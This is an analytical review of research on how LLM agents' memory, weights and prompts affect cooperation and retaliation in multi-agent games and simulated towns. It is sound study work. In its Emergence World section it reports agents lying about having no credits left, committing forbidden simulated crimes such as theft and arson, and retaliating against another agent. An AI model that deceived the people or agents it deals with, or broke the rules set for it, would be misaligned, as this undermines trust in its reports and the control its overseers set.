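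Cross, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothetical Minds*, treat a judgement as a guess to test. Their agent extends the design of *Generative Agents* and keeps several hypotheses about each other player's strategy, such as "always defects". The model predicts the player's next behaviour from each hypothesis, and the program compares the prediction with what happens. It then updates the hypothesis's value V:

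V ← V + 0.3 × (r − V)

where r is 1 for a correct prediction and −1 for a wrong one. The agent plans around a hypothesis once its value reaches 0.7, and stops relying on it when the value falls below that.

A hypothesis that starts at zero passes the threshold after four correct predictions in a row, which raise its value to 0.76. One wrong prediction then lowers it to 0.23, and even a hypothesis with a perfect value of 1 falls to 0.4 after one mistake. An agent that believes a partner always defects would therefore stop relying on that belief the first time the partner cooperated, but it could keep the label "unreliable" however many times the partner cooperated.

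This makes the agent quick to forgive, but also quick to drop a belief that is nearly right. If a partner cooperates 90% of the time, predicting cooperation is the best guess, yet every defection takes that hypothesis below the threshold. When no hypothesis passes, the agent defaults to the newest one, which the model may have written just after the defection.

Good predictions don't necessarily increase cooperation either. An agent that correctly predicts that its partner will cooperate whatever happens earns the most by defecting. Cross and colleagues measured their agent's rewards in 30 scenarios against scripted or trained opponents. It earned more than other language-model agents in most of them, but higher rewards don't necessarily mean more cooperation.

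The three designs differ in how a judgement changes.

| Design | What the program stores about a partner | What new evidence does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *Generative Agents* | Any number of conclusions, with pointers to their evidence | May lead to a new conclusion, but the old one stays |
| RepuNet | One current judgement and a score | Leads the model to replace the judgement |
| Hypothetical Minds | Several hypotheses, each with a value | Raises or lowers each value |

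In all three, an agent that avoids its partner gets no new first-hand evidence about that partner. RepuNet can partly make up for this through gossip. In Hypothetical Minds, a hypothesis keeps its value until there is new behaviour to test it on, so a false belief about an absent partner could last indefinitely.

### From one partner to a group

Reflection can also extend a judgement to people the agent has never met. Suppose an agent has lent money to five members of a guild, and only Cy failed to repay. The agent first concludes that Cy is unreliable. In a later reflection, it might combine this with other memories and conclude that guild members don't repay loans. The new conclusion cites the earlier conclusion about Cy, not the loan, so a reader must go down two levels of the tree to see that it rests on one unpaid loan.

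Some generalizing is sensible, because an agent has to base its first decision about a stranger on something. If four out of five members have been reliable, the counting rule from earlier gives the sixth a 5/7 (71%) chance of repaying. The stored conclusion would still lead the agent to turn the sixth member away.

Distrust can also spread through a group even when each judgement is about only one person. In one of Zhu and colleagues' proofs, donors refuse to give to anyone with a reported defection, and recipients report every donor's action truthfully. Suppose Max defects by accident. The next donor he meets refuses him, and Max reports a defection. Later donors refuse that donor, and their refusals produce more reports. The rule sustains cooperation as long as nobody defects by accident, but it can't distinguish cheating from justified punishment.

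Written gossip could include the reason for a refusal, which a bare label can't. Zhu and colleagues tested this indirectly by replacing the messages with a 1 or a 0. Cooperation dropped sharply when the agents had no agreed meaning for the digits. Even with an agreed meaning, several models cooperated less than they did with written messages. The missing context is a plausible reason, though the experiment didn't isolate the effect of explaining a refusal.

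RepuNet's design includes a kind of group judgement. When an agent hears gossip, the model rates its credibility partly by the speaker's reputation and partly by how much earlier gossip in the community the agent found unbelievable. A few liars can therefore make an agent doubt an honest speaker. Hypothetical Minds, by contrast, keeps a separate set of hypotheses for each player, so one player's failed predictions don't lower the value of a hypothesis about another.

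Some evidence suggests that agents can distrust one agent without distrusting the others. When Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always defected, the others donated to it less as its defections accumulated, and the researchers report that the rest of the community kept cooperating. But the agents in that game had individual names and no markers of group membership, so the models had little basis for extending a judgement about one agent to others like it.

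## Why models read the same record differently

When Zhu and colleagues removed the reflection module from their donation game, Kimi-K2 stopped donating but o4-mini kept donating. Both models had lost the same part of their memory, but a model's weights also affect how it uses the remaining text.

The cleanest evidence that models respond differently to identical records comes from the single decisions that Pal and colleagues collected, because every model was given the same description of the previous round. After mutual defection, Claude Sonnet 4 cooperated and GPT-4o defected, though it is much harder to find out why they differed.

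### Nearly identical records in a full game

Liu and colleagues used invented histories that gave several models nearly the same record during play. In the trust game, every model saw the same cooperation in 78 of the 80 visible rounds, yet GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in 36% of decisions and Llama-3.3-70B in 97%.

The other two rounds were real. Llama-3.3-70B nearly always saw two more rounds of cooperation, while GPT-OSS-20B usually saw a recent defection. When copies of a model play each other, their choices become part of the record they respond to next, which can turn a small difference in how models respond into a large difference in cooperation. Suppose two models both cooperate half the time after a round with any defection, but after a round of mutual cooperation, one cooperates 99% of the time and the other 90%. Over a long game, the first model cooperates 95% of the time and the second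 73%, so a 9-point difference in how they respond to mutual cooperation produces a 22-point difference in their overall cooperation rates.

The record also affected some models much more than others. As the number of real rounds varied from 2 to 80, Mistral-7B's cooperation stayed between 29% and 45%, while Llama-3.3-70B's ranged from 97% down to 7%. Ranking models by cooperation makes sense only for a particular kind of record, because the order changed with the number of real rounds. With 80, Mistral-7B was the most cooperative of the five models and Llama-4-Scout the least, but with two, Llama-4-Scout came second and Mistral-7B fourth.

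### What the agents wrote before choosing

Liu and colleagues propose that some models keep cooperating because they reason about the future instead of dwelling on the past. To test this, they counted words in 378,000 reasoning texts. One list of forward-looking terms includes "future", "signal" and "forgive". A second list, of history-following terms, includes "risk", "betray" and "pattern". If F and H are the numbers of matches, the forward-looking ratio is

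F / (F + H)

At k = 80, this ratio averaged 0.504 in the ten combinations of model and game they call immune, and 0.340 in the 18 where cooperation declined. The difference fits their explanation, but cooperation could also have raised the ratio. Agents in the immune combinations were mostly reading long records of cooperation, so they had less reason to write about risk and betrayal.

The word lists are also a rough measure of intent. The forward-looking list includes phrases such as "mutual cooperation", so it partly counts cooperation itself. The history-following list counts "consistently" even when an agent is describing a partner who consistently cooperates. In one text that the researchers give as an example of strategic cooperation, Llama-4-Scout reasons that undercutting its partner could provoke retaliation and decides to keep making the highest claim. This text contains one term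 from the printed forward-looking list ("future") and four from the history-following list ("consistently" twice, "risk" and "retaliate"). Its ratio is 0.20, well below the average for the combinations where cooperation declined.

The table shows a separate count of cooperative words, such as "trust" and "mutual", and defensive words, such as "betray" and "suspicious", per 1,000 words of reasoning at k = 2 and k = 80.

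| Model | Cooperative words | Defensive words |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 42.0 → 37.9 | 11.2 → 10.7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 30.4 → 28.3 | 11.5 → 12.3 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 23.8 → 19.1 | 17.5 → 16.9 |
| Mistral-7B | 16.8 → 10.7 | 9.9 → 9.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 35.6 → 15.3 | 14.4 → 12.9 |

Defensive language hardly changed, which is evidence against the idea that a longer record makes these models write more suspiciously. They did write less about cooperating. But an agent that has decided to defect has less reason to use words like "mutual", so this count also can't show whether the change in language or the decision to defect came first.

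The researchers also found that Llama-3.3-70B, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and Qwen3-30B mentioned defection in up to about 90% of their reasoning at k = 80 but still cooperated at high rates. They take this to mean that the models notice past defections and decide to cooperate despite them.

That is plausible for Qwen2.5-Coder-32B in the public goods game. It contributed in 97.9% of decisions, so 80 rounds of three players' moves would contain about five defections. In one printed text, the model wrote that one or two players had sometimes deviated but that players mostly contribute, and it contributed again. This is close to Rule B, which tolerates occasional defections.

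The explanation fits Llama-3.3-70B less well. In three of the four games, it cooperated in every decision at k = 80, so its record contained no defections to override. Any mention of defection in those games must refer to the rules or to possible future defections.

When it could see 20 rounds, GPT-OSS-20B wrote that it would contribute only once both other players had contributed together. If all three copies follow this plan, none of them will contribute first, so caution can block cooperation without any hostility.

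### Training one model to look ahead

Changing a model's reasoning directly is a better test than counting its words. Liu and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Mistral-7B (training it further on selected examples) with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed.

The examples came from six models' reasoning in the public goods game. The researchers discarded texts without forward-looking keywords and had Llama-3.3-70B grade 12,000 of the rest on how forward-looking, coherent and specific about the history they were. They kept high-scoring texts that also had more forward-looking terms than history-following ones. After limiting near-repeats, they had 1,843 texts and used 1,751 for training. The table shows the cooperation rate, in percent, before and after training.

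| Game | k = 2 | k = 80 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 97 → 100 | 85 → 100 |
| Public goods | 75 → 100 | 50 → 100 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 25 → 71 | 17 → 96 |
| Trust game | 38 → 92 | 35 → 100 |

The rules and the memory design stayed the same, so this is strong evidence that the weights affect cooperation. The training didn't seem to damage the model otherwise, since its scores on general tests of maths, knowledge and coding changed by less than three points.

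It is less clear that looking ahead caused the improvement. The researchers didn't select texts by the action chosen, but 98% of the forward-looking texts ended in cooperation. Training on them therefore taught cooperation as well as forward-looking reasoning, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't fully separate the two.

They argue that the model can't just have memorized an answer, because it also cooperated in games it hadn't trained on. The best evidence is the traveler's dilemma. A0 was the cooperative answer in the training game, but in the traveler's dilemma it is the lowest claim and A3 is the highest. A model that had only learned to answer A0 would have done worse after training. Cooperation in the traveler's dilemma was still unstable, and at k = 5, 20 and 40 some of the eight runs fell to low claims.

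The trust game and the prisoner's dilemma are weaker evidence because A0 is the cooperative action in the printed rules for both games, as it was in training. However, the paper's main text gives different labels for the prisoner's dilemma.

The model may have learned to prefer cooperation in any game, whether or not it reasons about the future. To check this, the researchers could train another copy on texts that end in cooperation for a different reason, such as matching what the other players did last time. If that copy cooperated just as much, reasoning about the future wouldn't be necessary for the cooperation.

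The fine-tuned copies also played each other, which filled their records with cooperation. An agent that always cooperates would score the same in these games, but a partner that always defects could exploit it indefinitely. Testing the fine-tuned model against a scripted defector would show whether it had become better at resolving conflicts or had just stopped responding to defection.

### Choosing without written reasoning

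If the way a model reasons about its record causes the decline in cooperation, removing the reasoning should reduce the decline. Liu and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a prompt that told agents to output only an action. The largest change was in the trust game at k = 80, where Llama-3.3-70B cooperated in 100% of decisions without written reasoning and 6.9% with it. In the other three games, the same model always cooperated, with or without written reasoning.

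For each model, the researchers highlight the game in which written reasoning reduced cooperation most. Across all 28 combinations of model and game at k = 80, cooperation was higher without written reasoning in 17, lower in four and unchanged in seven. Many of the differences were small, but most of the large ones were increases. Without reasoning, Gemma-3-12B's cooperation rose from 35% to 100% in the traveler's dilemma but fell from 53% to 0% in the public goods game.

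Some models still cooperated less with longer windows when they gave no written reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma fell from 97% at k = 2 to 25% at k = 80, and GPT-OSS-120B's in the trust game fell from 91% to 2%. OpenAI designed both models to reason before they answer, so the instruction may have hidden their reasoning without preventing it.

In several combinations, cooperation jumps at the k = 3 window and then returns to its previous level. The table gives cooperation rates in percent.

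| Combination | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 5 | k = 3 with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B, public goods | 0 | 79 | 0 | 71 |
| Mistral-7B, public goods | 100 | 75 | 100 | 71 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B, traveler's dilemma | 1 | 99 | 0 | 96 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, trust game | 100 | 61 | 100 | 51 |

The odd values are all close to the results with reasoning. Perhaps the agents at k = 3 received a different prompt and did reason after all. This wouldn't affect the comparison at k = 80, but it makes the curves across windows unreliable at k = 3.

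Even where removing reasoning clearly helped, the versions of a model with and without reasoning were responding to different records. In the trust game, copies of Llama-3.3-70B that didn't write out their reasoning cooperated throughout, so they never had a defection to respond to. Reasoning may lead an agent to start a conflict or to prolong one. Giving both versions the same 80-round record containing one defection would test the second possibility separately.

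### One model with and without a personality

Two agents with the same weights can also respond differently to similar records. In the main simulation by Hishiki and colleagues, each agent's prompt included scores for five personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a tendency towards anxiety). The researchers drew each score at random around an average of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. They then ran the same Gemini model again without the personality section.

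| Window | Cooperation with personalities | Cooperation without | Neighbours with personalities | Neighbours without |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 89.9% | 96.2% | 17.6 | 15.8 |
| 1 | 26.0% | 83.4% | 3.8 | 7.1 |
| 2 | 13.9% | 75.0% | 2.7 | 7.6 |
| 3 | 7.8% | 50.9% | 2.5 | 7.1 |

A longer record reduced cooperation whether or not agents had personalities, but it did so far more when they had them. Hishiki and colleagues describe cooperation without personalities as broadly maintained. That description fits the results for one or two rounds of history better than those for three rounds, where cooperation had fallen by almost half. The results without personalities also come from only three trials per history length, compared with ten for the results with personalities.

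Unlike many of the agents in the trust game and prisoner's dilemma experiments, these agents had to deal with some defections, because the program reversed 3% of their choices at random. With seven neighbours and three rounds of history, an agent reads about 21 past moves by others. Even if everyone had meant to cooperate, at least one of those moves would be a defection 47% of the time. The agents without personalities must therefore have tolerated some defections to cooperate as much as they did.

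The researchers think that agents with low agreeableness or high neuroticism defected first, and that the records of those defections then spread distrust. Agents' personality scores did affect their behaviour. With one round of history, cooperation rate had a correlation of 0.55 with agreeableness and −0.23 with neuroticism.

But the differences between agents may not have caused the collapse. Telling a model how neurotic it is might make it more wary, whatever the level. Giving every agent a score of 0.5 on all five traits would test this. If cooperation still collapsed, that would show the collapse doesn't need a few unusually suspicious agents to start it.

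In the notation used earlier, θ and M were the same in both versions, and only the wording of the prompt, which is part of G, differed. A few lines about an agent's personality can therefore make it seem vengeful, even when its weights and memory design haven't changed.

### The tone of longer records

Hishiki and colleagues also tried to measure how agents interpreted their records. They took the sentences in each agent's reasoning that contained words such as "past", "history" or "remember", and had a separate language model score their tone from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive).

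| Window | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average tone, all 500 steps | +0.60 | +0.06 | −0.02 | −0.24 |
| Average tone, first 30 steps | +0.49 | +0.24 | +0.21 | −0.09 |

Over the whole simulation, agents with longer records lived among more defectors, which could explain their more negative tone. The researchers therefore looked separately at the first 30 steps, before the population had settled. Longer records already made the tone more negative in those steps, so they conclude that the effect is a property of Gemini itself.

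That conclusion is too strong. About half of the agents started as defectors, so even the earliest records contained many defections, and an agent that could see three rounds had more of them to describe. Its negative tone might accurately describe what had happened. To isolate the model's interpretation, the researchers would have to compare the tone of its responses across records that differ in length but have the same share of defections.

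The required answer also put the reasoning last, after the agent's movement and its choice to cooperate or defect. A language model writes its answer in order, so the reasoning could not have influenced the choice and may only have justified it. The agents in *The Memory Curse* reasoned before choosing, so their texts are somewhat better evidence of how they reached a decision.

### Three newer models and the same partners

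Scripted partners avoid some of these problems, because every model then faces partners that follow the same rules. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (de Melo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2 in prisoner's dilemmas of 20 rounds. Each scripted partner was either generous, rewarding cooperation and treating defection leniently, or extortionate, cooperating just enough to encourage the model but often exploiting it.

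Before the game, the model read that its partner had a cooperative reputation, a competitive one, or none. After each round, it saw a picture of the partner's face, which could show emotions such as joy, regret or anger. Each model played ten games in each of the 18 combinations of script, reputation and emotion.

The three models' average cooperation rates ranged only from 52% to 57%. All three responded strongly to the partner's behaviour, cooperating in 91% of rounds with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. De Melo and colleagues also worked out which simple strategy best fitted each model's moves. The same strategy fitted all three models in 12 of the 18 combinations. Five of the other six involved a partner with a competitive reputation.

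| Partner | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competitive reputation, extortionate | Mostly "always defect" | "Always defect" | Mostly tit-for-tat |
| Competitive reputation, generous | Defected at first, then cooperated | Mostly tit-for-tat | Tit-for-tat |
| Generous, any reputation: cooperation in the last round | 90 of 90 games | 55 of 90 games | 0 of 90 games |

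The records differed because the partner's script responded to each model's moves. A model that defected first then read a different history from one that cooperated. But the results in the last round are too far apart for chance to explain.

Gemini's choices in that round also depended on its partner's reputation, a description from before the game, even after 19 rounds of direct experience. It cooperated in 26 of 30 games with generous partners who had a cooperative reputation, but in only 9 of 30 with generous partners who had a competitive one. The effect was stronger in the older GPT-4o, which cooperated in the last round of only 22 of 117 games with generous partners labelled competitive. Claude 3.5 Sonnet cooperated in all 117. Two open models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5, also rarely cooperated with partners who had a competitive reputation, even generous ones.

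The best-fitting strategies can hide differences between models. "Always cooperate" was the best fit for GPT-5.2 in five of the six combinations where a generous partner had a cooperative reputation or no reputation. But GPT-5.2 defected in the last round of all of those games, when its partner could no longer punish it.

de Melo and colleagues also asked the models to rate how likely the partner was to cooperate next. These ratings help to separate how a model reads its record from what it chooses to do. The partner's facial expressions changed the newer models' predictions, for example, but had no significant overall effect on their decisions.

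GPT-5.2 sometimes defected in the last round even when it expected its partner to cooperate. When a generous partner had a cooperative reputation and showed cooperative emotions, GPT-5.2 rated the partner's likelihood of cooperating in the last round at 0.88 on average, where 1 means that cooperation is very likely. It defected in all ten of those games. Claude cooperated every time, even though its average rating was as low as 0.77 in some combinations. A researcher who saw only the moves might mistake GPT-5.2's defections for a grudge.

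## When memory effects are credited to the model's character

Readers can misread a whole study as easily as they can misread one model's last-round defections. If all the agents in a study use the same memory design, the results show how each model behaves with that design, but headlines and summaries tend to present them as facts about the models themselves. Published numbers from one simple game show how misleading that can be.

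### Two models that trade places

In the traveler's dilemma run by Liu and colleagues, two copies of a model each claimed from 2 to 5 points, and only a claim of 5 counted as cooperation. The table shows cooperation rates, in percent, for two of the seven models with one and two rounds of history.

| | k = 1 | k = 2 | Change from the extra round |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100.0 | 70.3 | −29.7 |
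| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 0.4 | 99.2 | +98.8 |
| Gemma's lead over Scout | +99.6 | −28.9 | |

A researcher who showed agents one past round would conclude that Gemma always cooperates and Scout almost never does, but would rank Scout as much more cooperative than Gemma after showing them two.

We can work out how much of this comes from the model, how much from the window, and how much from the combination. The model effect is Gemma's lead, averaged over the two windows:

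(99.6 − 28.9) / 2 = 35.4 points

The memory effect is the change from the extra round, averaged over the two models:

(−29.7 + 98.8) / 2 = 34.6 points

The interaction is the difference between the two models' changes:

98.8 − (−29.7) = 128.5 points

With no interaction, the extra round would change both rates by the same amount. Gemma would lead by 35 points at either window, and it would make sense to call it the more cooperative model. But Gemma doesn't lead by 35 points at either window, and neither model gains 35 points from the extra round. A standard sum-of-squares breakdown attributes 19% of the variation among the four rates to the model, 18% to the window and 63% to the interaction.

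So neither model has a single cooperation rate in this game. In the notation C(θ, M, G), changing M alone moved the two models' rates in opposite directions. Averaging over windows doesn't produce a single rate either, because the average depends on which windows the researcher chose. Over k = 1 and k = 2, Gemma averages 85% and Scout 50%. Over k = 2 and k = 80, Gemma averages 53% and Scout almost 100%.

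This example is extreme, and two details make it less dramatic than it looks. Gemma leads at only one of the nine windows in the study, k = 1. The scoring also exaggerates the gap there. Scout's agents earned 4.01 points on average at k = 1, so nearly all of them were claiming 4 instead of 5. But the ranking still reverses if we compare payoffs, which give Gemma 5.00 to Scout's 4.01 at k = 1, and 4.32 to Scout's 4.94 at k = 2. (These averages count each round 1% less than the one before.)

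As with the other odd results at k = 1, the agents were probably repeating their opening moves. Gemma's average of 5.00 is consistent with this. If even two of its three pairs had opened below 5, the average would have rounded to 4.99 or less. Gemma's copies may open with 5 and Scout's with 4. That would be a real difference between the models, but only of one point in the first move, which the one-round window preserved for the rest of the game.

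Rankings can also reverse between more ordinary windows. In the trust game, GPT-OSS-120B cooperated in 99% of decisions at k = 3 and Mistral-7B in 39%. At k = 80, the rates were 7% and 35%. The order reverses between k = 10 and k = 20, so two researchers who each picked a reasonable-looking window could publish opposite rankings. The models' ranking by payoff also reverses in this game.

Some results hold across memory windows. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B cooperated in at least 90% of trust game decisions at every window from 1 to 80, so the claim that it cooperates with copies of itself in this game depends little on which of those windows the experimenter chose.

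### Emergence World

In a laboratory game, a reader can at least look up k, but it is harder to tell what agents remembered when they wrote much of their memory themselves. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated town that their company, Emergence AI, ran in five versions for 15 days each.

Each town had ten agents. Four towns each used a different model for all ten, and the fifth used a mixture of the four models. Agents could visit more than 40 places, talk, write blogs, vote on laws and trade credits. They could also punch each other, steal credits and set fire to buildings, although the rules forbade it. An agent needed credits to recharge its energy and died if its energy reached zero.

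The agents had several kinds of memory.

| Memory | Who writes it | How it reaches the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Event log | The program, automatically | The agent searches it |
| Diary | The agent | The agent chooses to read it |
| Relationships | The agent picks a label, such as "rival" or "best friend" | The prompt lists them, from close bonds to tensions |
| Long-term memories | The agent | The prompt lists them |
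| "Soul" | The agent | The prompt includes these core beliefs, which take priority over the rest |

The prompt also included condensed summaries of past experiences and conversations. Agents could delete their own memories and share them with others.

The table shows the results for the towns. Crimes are completed punches, thefts and arson attacks. Deceptions are false statements that a classifier flagged and the researchers confirmed against the town's records.

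| Model | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Confirmed deceptions | New articles in the constitution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 18 | 32 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 5 | 12 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0, after four days | 183 | 4 | 0 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0, after a week | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 | 12 | 15 |

The crime counts for the four single-model towns come from a Fortune article by Angelo (2026), *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*. Its headline calls Claude "the safest" and reports that Grok "committed 180 crimes and went extinct within 4 days". The article covers the tools, laws and economic pressures, but not the memory systems. It says the GPT-5-mini agents "forgot to prioritize their own survival", but does not discuss what they could remember.

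Other coverage also attributed the results to the model. Gizmodo described Grok as "known for lacking guardrails". The accounts don't agree on what happened in the Gemini town. Angelo writes that only the Claude town kept its whole population, although the Gemini town did too. The OECD's *Grok AI Causes Total Societal Collapse in Simulation* (2026), an AI-written entry in a database of AI incidents, reports that Gemini maintained order, although Gemini's agents committed the most crimes.

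### What changing the model showed

The comparison is still informative. The towns started with the same roles, rules and tools, and with empty memories and neutral relationships. Replacing the model led to very different societies, and Akkil and colleagues report that each town's broad pattern recurred across repeated runs.

Some of the difference also appeared before the agents had much to remember. In the Grok town, an agent named Blackbox punched another, Anchor, within hours of the start, and Anchor immediately hit back. Threats and a theft followed within 90 minutes. On the first day, the classifier flagged 51 actions in the Grok town, 14 in the Gemini town and none in the Claude town. These counts include failed attempts and mere mentions of crimes, but accumulated grudges can't easily explain a gap that appeared so early.

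The prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to regain influence, then warned that physical violence was criminal. The models may have differed mainly in which of these conflicting instructions they followed, so the early violence doesn't necessarily mean that Grok is aggressive by nature.

A few other settings also varied with the model. Each model ran with its vendor's default context window and temperature (a setting for how random its output is), and the Grok agents used a version labelled "non-reasoning". In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, written reasoning drastically changed how much some models cooperated, so another version of Grok might have behaved differently.

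### A memory that changes with the model

Replacing the model also changed which model wrote the memories, which is the larger problem. The relationship labels show how much the resulting records could differ. Each of the ten agents in a town could label its relationships with the nine others, making 90 possible relationships. Gemini's agents labelled 43 of them, Claude's about 32 and GPT-5-mini's about one. Claude's agents used only five of the 20 available label types, while Gemini's used nine.

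The gap between two towns therefore combines the effects of which model makes the decisions and which model wrote the memories. In the Grok town, 4.6% of all actions were violations, and in the Claude town none were. A third town, where Claude makes the decisions but reads memories that Grok's agents wrote, would separate the two effects. If 1% of actions there were violations, the change of decision-maker would account for 3.6 of the 4.6 points and the change of memories for 1. If 4% were, the decision-maker would account for only 0.6 points and the memories for 4. The study didn't include such a town, so the published results fit both possibilities equally well.

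All five towns also used the same kinds of memory, so the study can't show whether the order of these four models depends on the memory design. It could, since one extra visible round reversed the order of Gemma and Scout. A program that stored no relationship labels might have produced fewer feuds or fewer alliances, and might have affected one model more than another.

### A Claude agent that retaliated

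The mixed town gives some evidence that an agent's record matters. Kade, an agent running on Claude, committed no violations in 1,826 actions in the all-Claude town. In the mixed town, a Gemini agent called Flora began burning down buildings on day 4. On day 10, after Flora had burned Kade's home twice and the library twice, Kade threatened her and then stole from her twice. In the threat, Kade counted the attacks on its home and the library and put Flora's total at 27 burned buildings.

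Kade could hardly have listed that history unless some part of the memory system had kept it and returned it to the model. This doesn't show that Kade would have stayed peaceful without the record, because the arson also did damage that Kade could see. But it does show why the all-Claude result is weak evidence about retaliation, since that town had no crimes and its agents had no recorded violence to avenge. Likewise, the models that seemed immune to long histories because their copies never defected had no recorded defections to retaliate against.

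Grok's behaviour changed more. Its agents' violation rate fell from 4.6% in their own town to 0.4% in the mixed one. Akkil and colleagues attribute this to the surrounding population, whose norms they believe can restrain an agent or encourage it to misbehave. Memory could be part of the reason, since Grok's agents in the mixed town had fewer attacks by other Grok agents to remember. The roles also differed, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents, all in different jobs. One of them committed nine of their ten violations.

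### How long the town ran

The Claude town had the fewest crimes but the most confirmed deceptions. In most of these, an agent told others that it had no credits left and would shut down, when it still had some according to the records. The Claude town also ran for longer than the Grok town. It had 18 deceptions in 15 days, or about one a day, which is about the same rate as the Grok town's four in four days.

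Timing also matters for memory. The classifier flagged no actions in the Claude town on the first nine dates in its log, then 29 on the remaining eight. Eleven of these belonged to experiments that the agents had announced, so the researchers counted them separately. A test that stopped after the ninth date would have found no deception. By the later dates, the agents had longer memories, but also new laws and a different distribution of credits, and the study doesn't show which of these changes led to the lies.

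Akkil and colleagues are inconsistent about what their results establish. When they define their crime measure, they write that a high count under identical rules shows that coercive behaviour is "attributable to the model rather than to environmental conditions". But in their list of limitations, they say the results illustrate what the platform can reveal and aren't causal claims about the models.

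The paper's limitations support the more cautious reading. The numbers come from one representative run of each town, and the paper doesn't report how much the figures varied between runs. Every town had the same ten characters and the same 15-day limit. The models were cheaper versions, so a company's best model might behave differently. Crimes, votes and classifier flags are imperfect measures of order and governance. The paper's list of limitations doesn't mention that each model wrote part of its own memory, or that all the towns shared one memory design.

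### Giving one agent another's memory

Moving memories from one agent to another tests their effect more directly. Alisch, Murthy and colleagues did this in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (2026), with 50 agents that exchanged posts and messages on three simulated social platforms. Each agent had a fixed persona and a memory it wrote itself, but no assigned goal. All ran on the same model, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B.

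In one world, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona. They saved complete copies of the agents at regular intervals, which let them combine one agent's persona with another's memory and test the result outside the running world.

The test's 40 tasks produced 105 measurements of personality and behaviour. Using these measurements as coordinates, we can calculate each agent's distance from the average ordinary agent. A distance of 0 is that average, and 1 is the farthest point the authoritarian agent reached. The table shows the mean distances. The values for the two combinations are averages over 20 ordinary agents, each paired with the same authoritarian agent.

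| | Ordinary agent's memory | Authoritarian agent's memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary persona | 0.187 | 0.604 |
| Authoritarian persona | 0.567 | 0.898 |

An ordinary agent that kept its persona but received the authoritarian agent's memory moved this far towards the authoritarian agent:

(0.604 − 0.187) / (0.898 − 0.187) = 59%

An ordinary agent that kept its memory but received the authoritarian persona moved 53% of the way. Alisch and colleagues round both figures to about 60%. Memory had the larger effect in 15 of the 20 pairs. The difference was statistically significant but small, so the main result is that memory mattered about as much as the persona.

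The two percentages add up to more than 100, so they aren't shares of a total. The effects overlap, probably because the authoritarian agent's persona had already shaped its memory. That agent chose what to record and described it in its own words, so giving its memory to another agent passes on opinions as well as events, and the experiment can't separate the two.

These results are more consistent than those for Gemma and Scout. The authoritarian memory raised the distance by 0.417 with the ordinary persona and by 0.331 with the authoritarian one. The two increases are similar in size, so it makes sense to speak of a memory effect here.

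The experiment is limited as evidence about cooperation because none of the agents played a social dilemma. It measured general behaviour on a battery of tasks, and an agent can become more like an authoritarian without becoming more or less willing to forgive a defection.

Also, every agent ran on the same model, so the experiment varied memory (M) and the persona in the prompt (G), but not the model's weights (θ). It shows that memory can be as powerful as a description of the agent's character, but not whether it can outweigh the differences between Claude and Grok.

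Finally, all 20 pairs had the same unusual donor. An ordinary agent's memory might have had less effect on another ordinary agent, and Alisch and colleagues suggest that persona could matter more than memory for some donors, or the reverse.

### When relationships follow the memory

Alisch and colleagues also swapped the memories and conversation histories of two active agents, Leonard and Jacquelynn, inside a running world. This comes closer to cooperation because other agents could respond, and Leonard and Jacquelynn each had a regular partner. The researchers left the two agents' personas in place and let the world run for another 24 hours.

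The agent with Jacquelynn's persona and Leonard's memory sent 1,148 messages to other agents, compared with 53 without the swap. More than a third of them went to Leonard's former partners. Leonard's regular partner, Mary, also changed whom she messaged. Without the swap, she sent 574 messages to Leonard's account. After it, she sent that account none and sent 30 to the account that now held his memory.

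So the relationship partly moved with the memory. Mary kept her own persona and memory, but she now got different messages from each account. An agent given a memory of being cheated might likewise punish a partner it had never met, and the partner might then retaliate. Nobody has tested this in a game, and the evidence from Leonard and Jacquelynn covers only one pair over one day. The swap also included their conversation histories, so the stored memories alone may have had a smaller effect.

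The researchers made six live transplants, four of memory and two of persona. Agents given a new memory moved 93% of the way to the donor's balance of private messages and public posts, while agents given a new persona moved only 13% of the way. But both kinds of transplant changed how active the agents were by about the same amount.

### The agent as model plus memory

A defender of the headlines could reply that customers deal with a complete agent, made up of the model, its stored memories and the program around them, because nobody deploys a model's weights alone. If an agent keeps retaliating over past disputes, the customer suffers whether the behavior comes from the weights or from the stored memories. On this view, the result for the whole agent is the relevant one, and only researchers care about separating the model's effect from the memory's.

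Both groups of researchers offer some support for this. Akkil and colleagues argue that safety analysis should cover the whole deployed system, including the population of agents and its environment, because a model that passes a test on its own may behave unsafely among other agents. Alisch and colleagues describe memory as a possible source of an agent's identity, alongside its persona.

The reply also holds for memories that the model writes. If a model tends to record every slight and later acts on those records, its note-taking is part of its behavior. An experiment that forced it to use neutral notes would hide a trait that matters in practice. For a company choosing between two finished agents, with the memory design fixed, a comparison like the one in *Emergence World* measures the right thing, though the company would still want more runs and conditions closer to its own.

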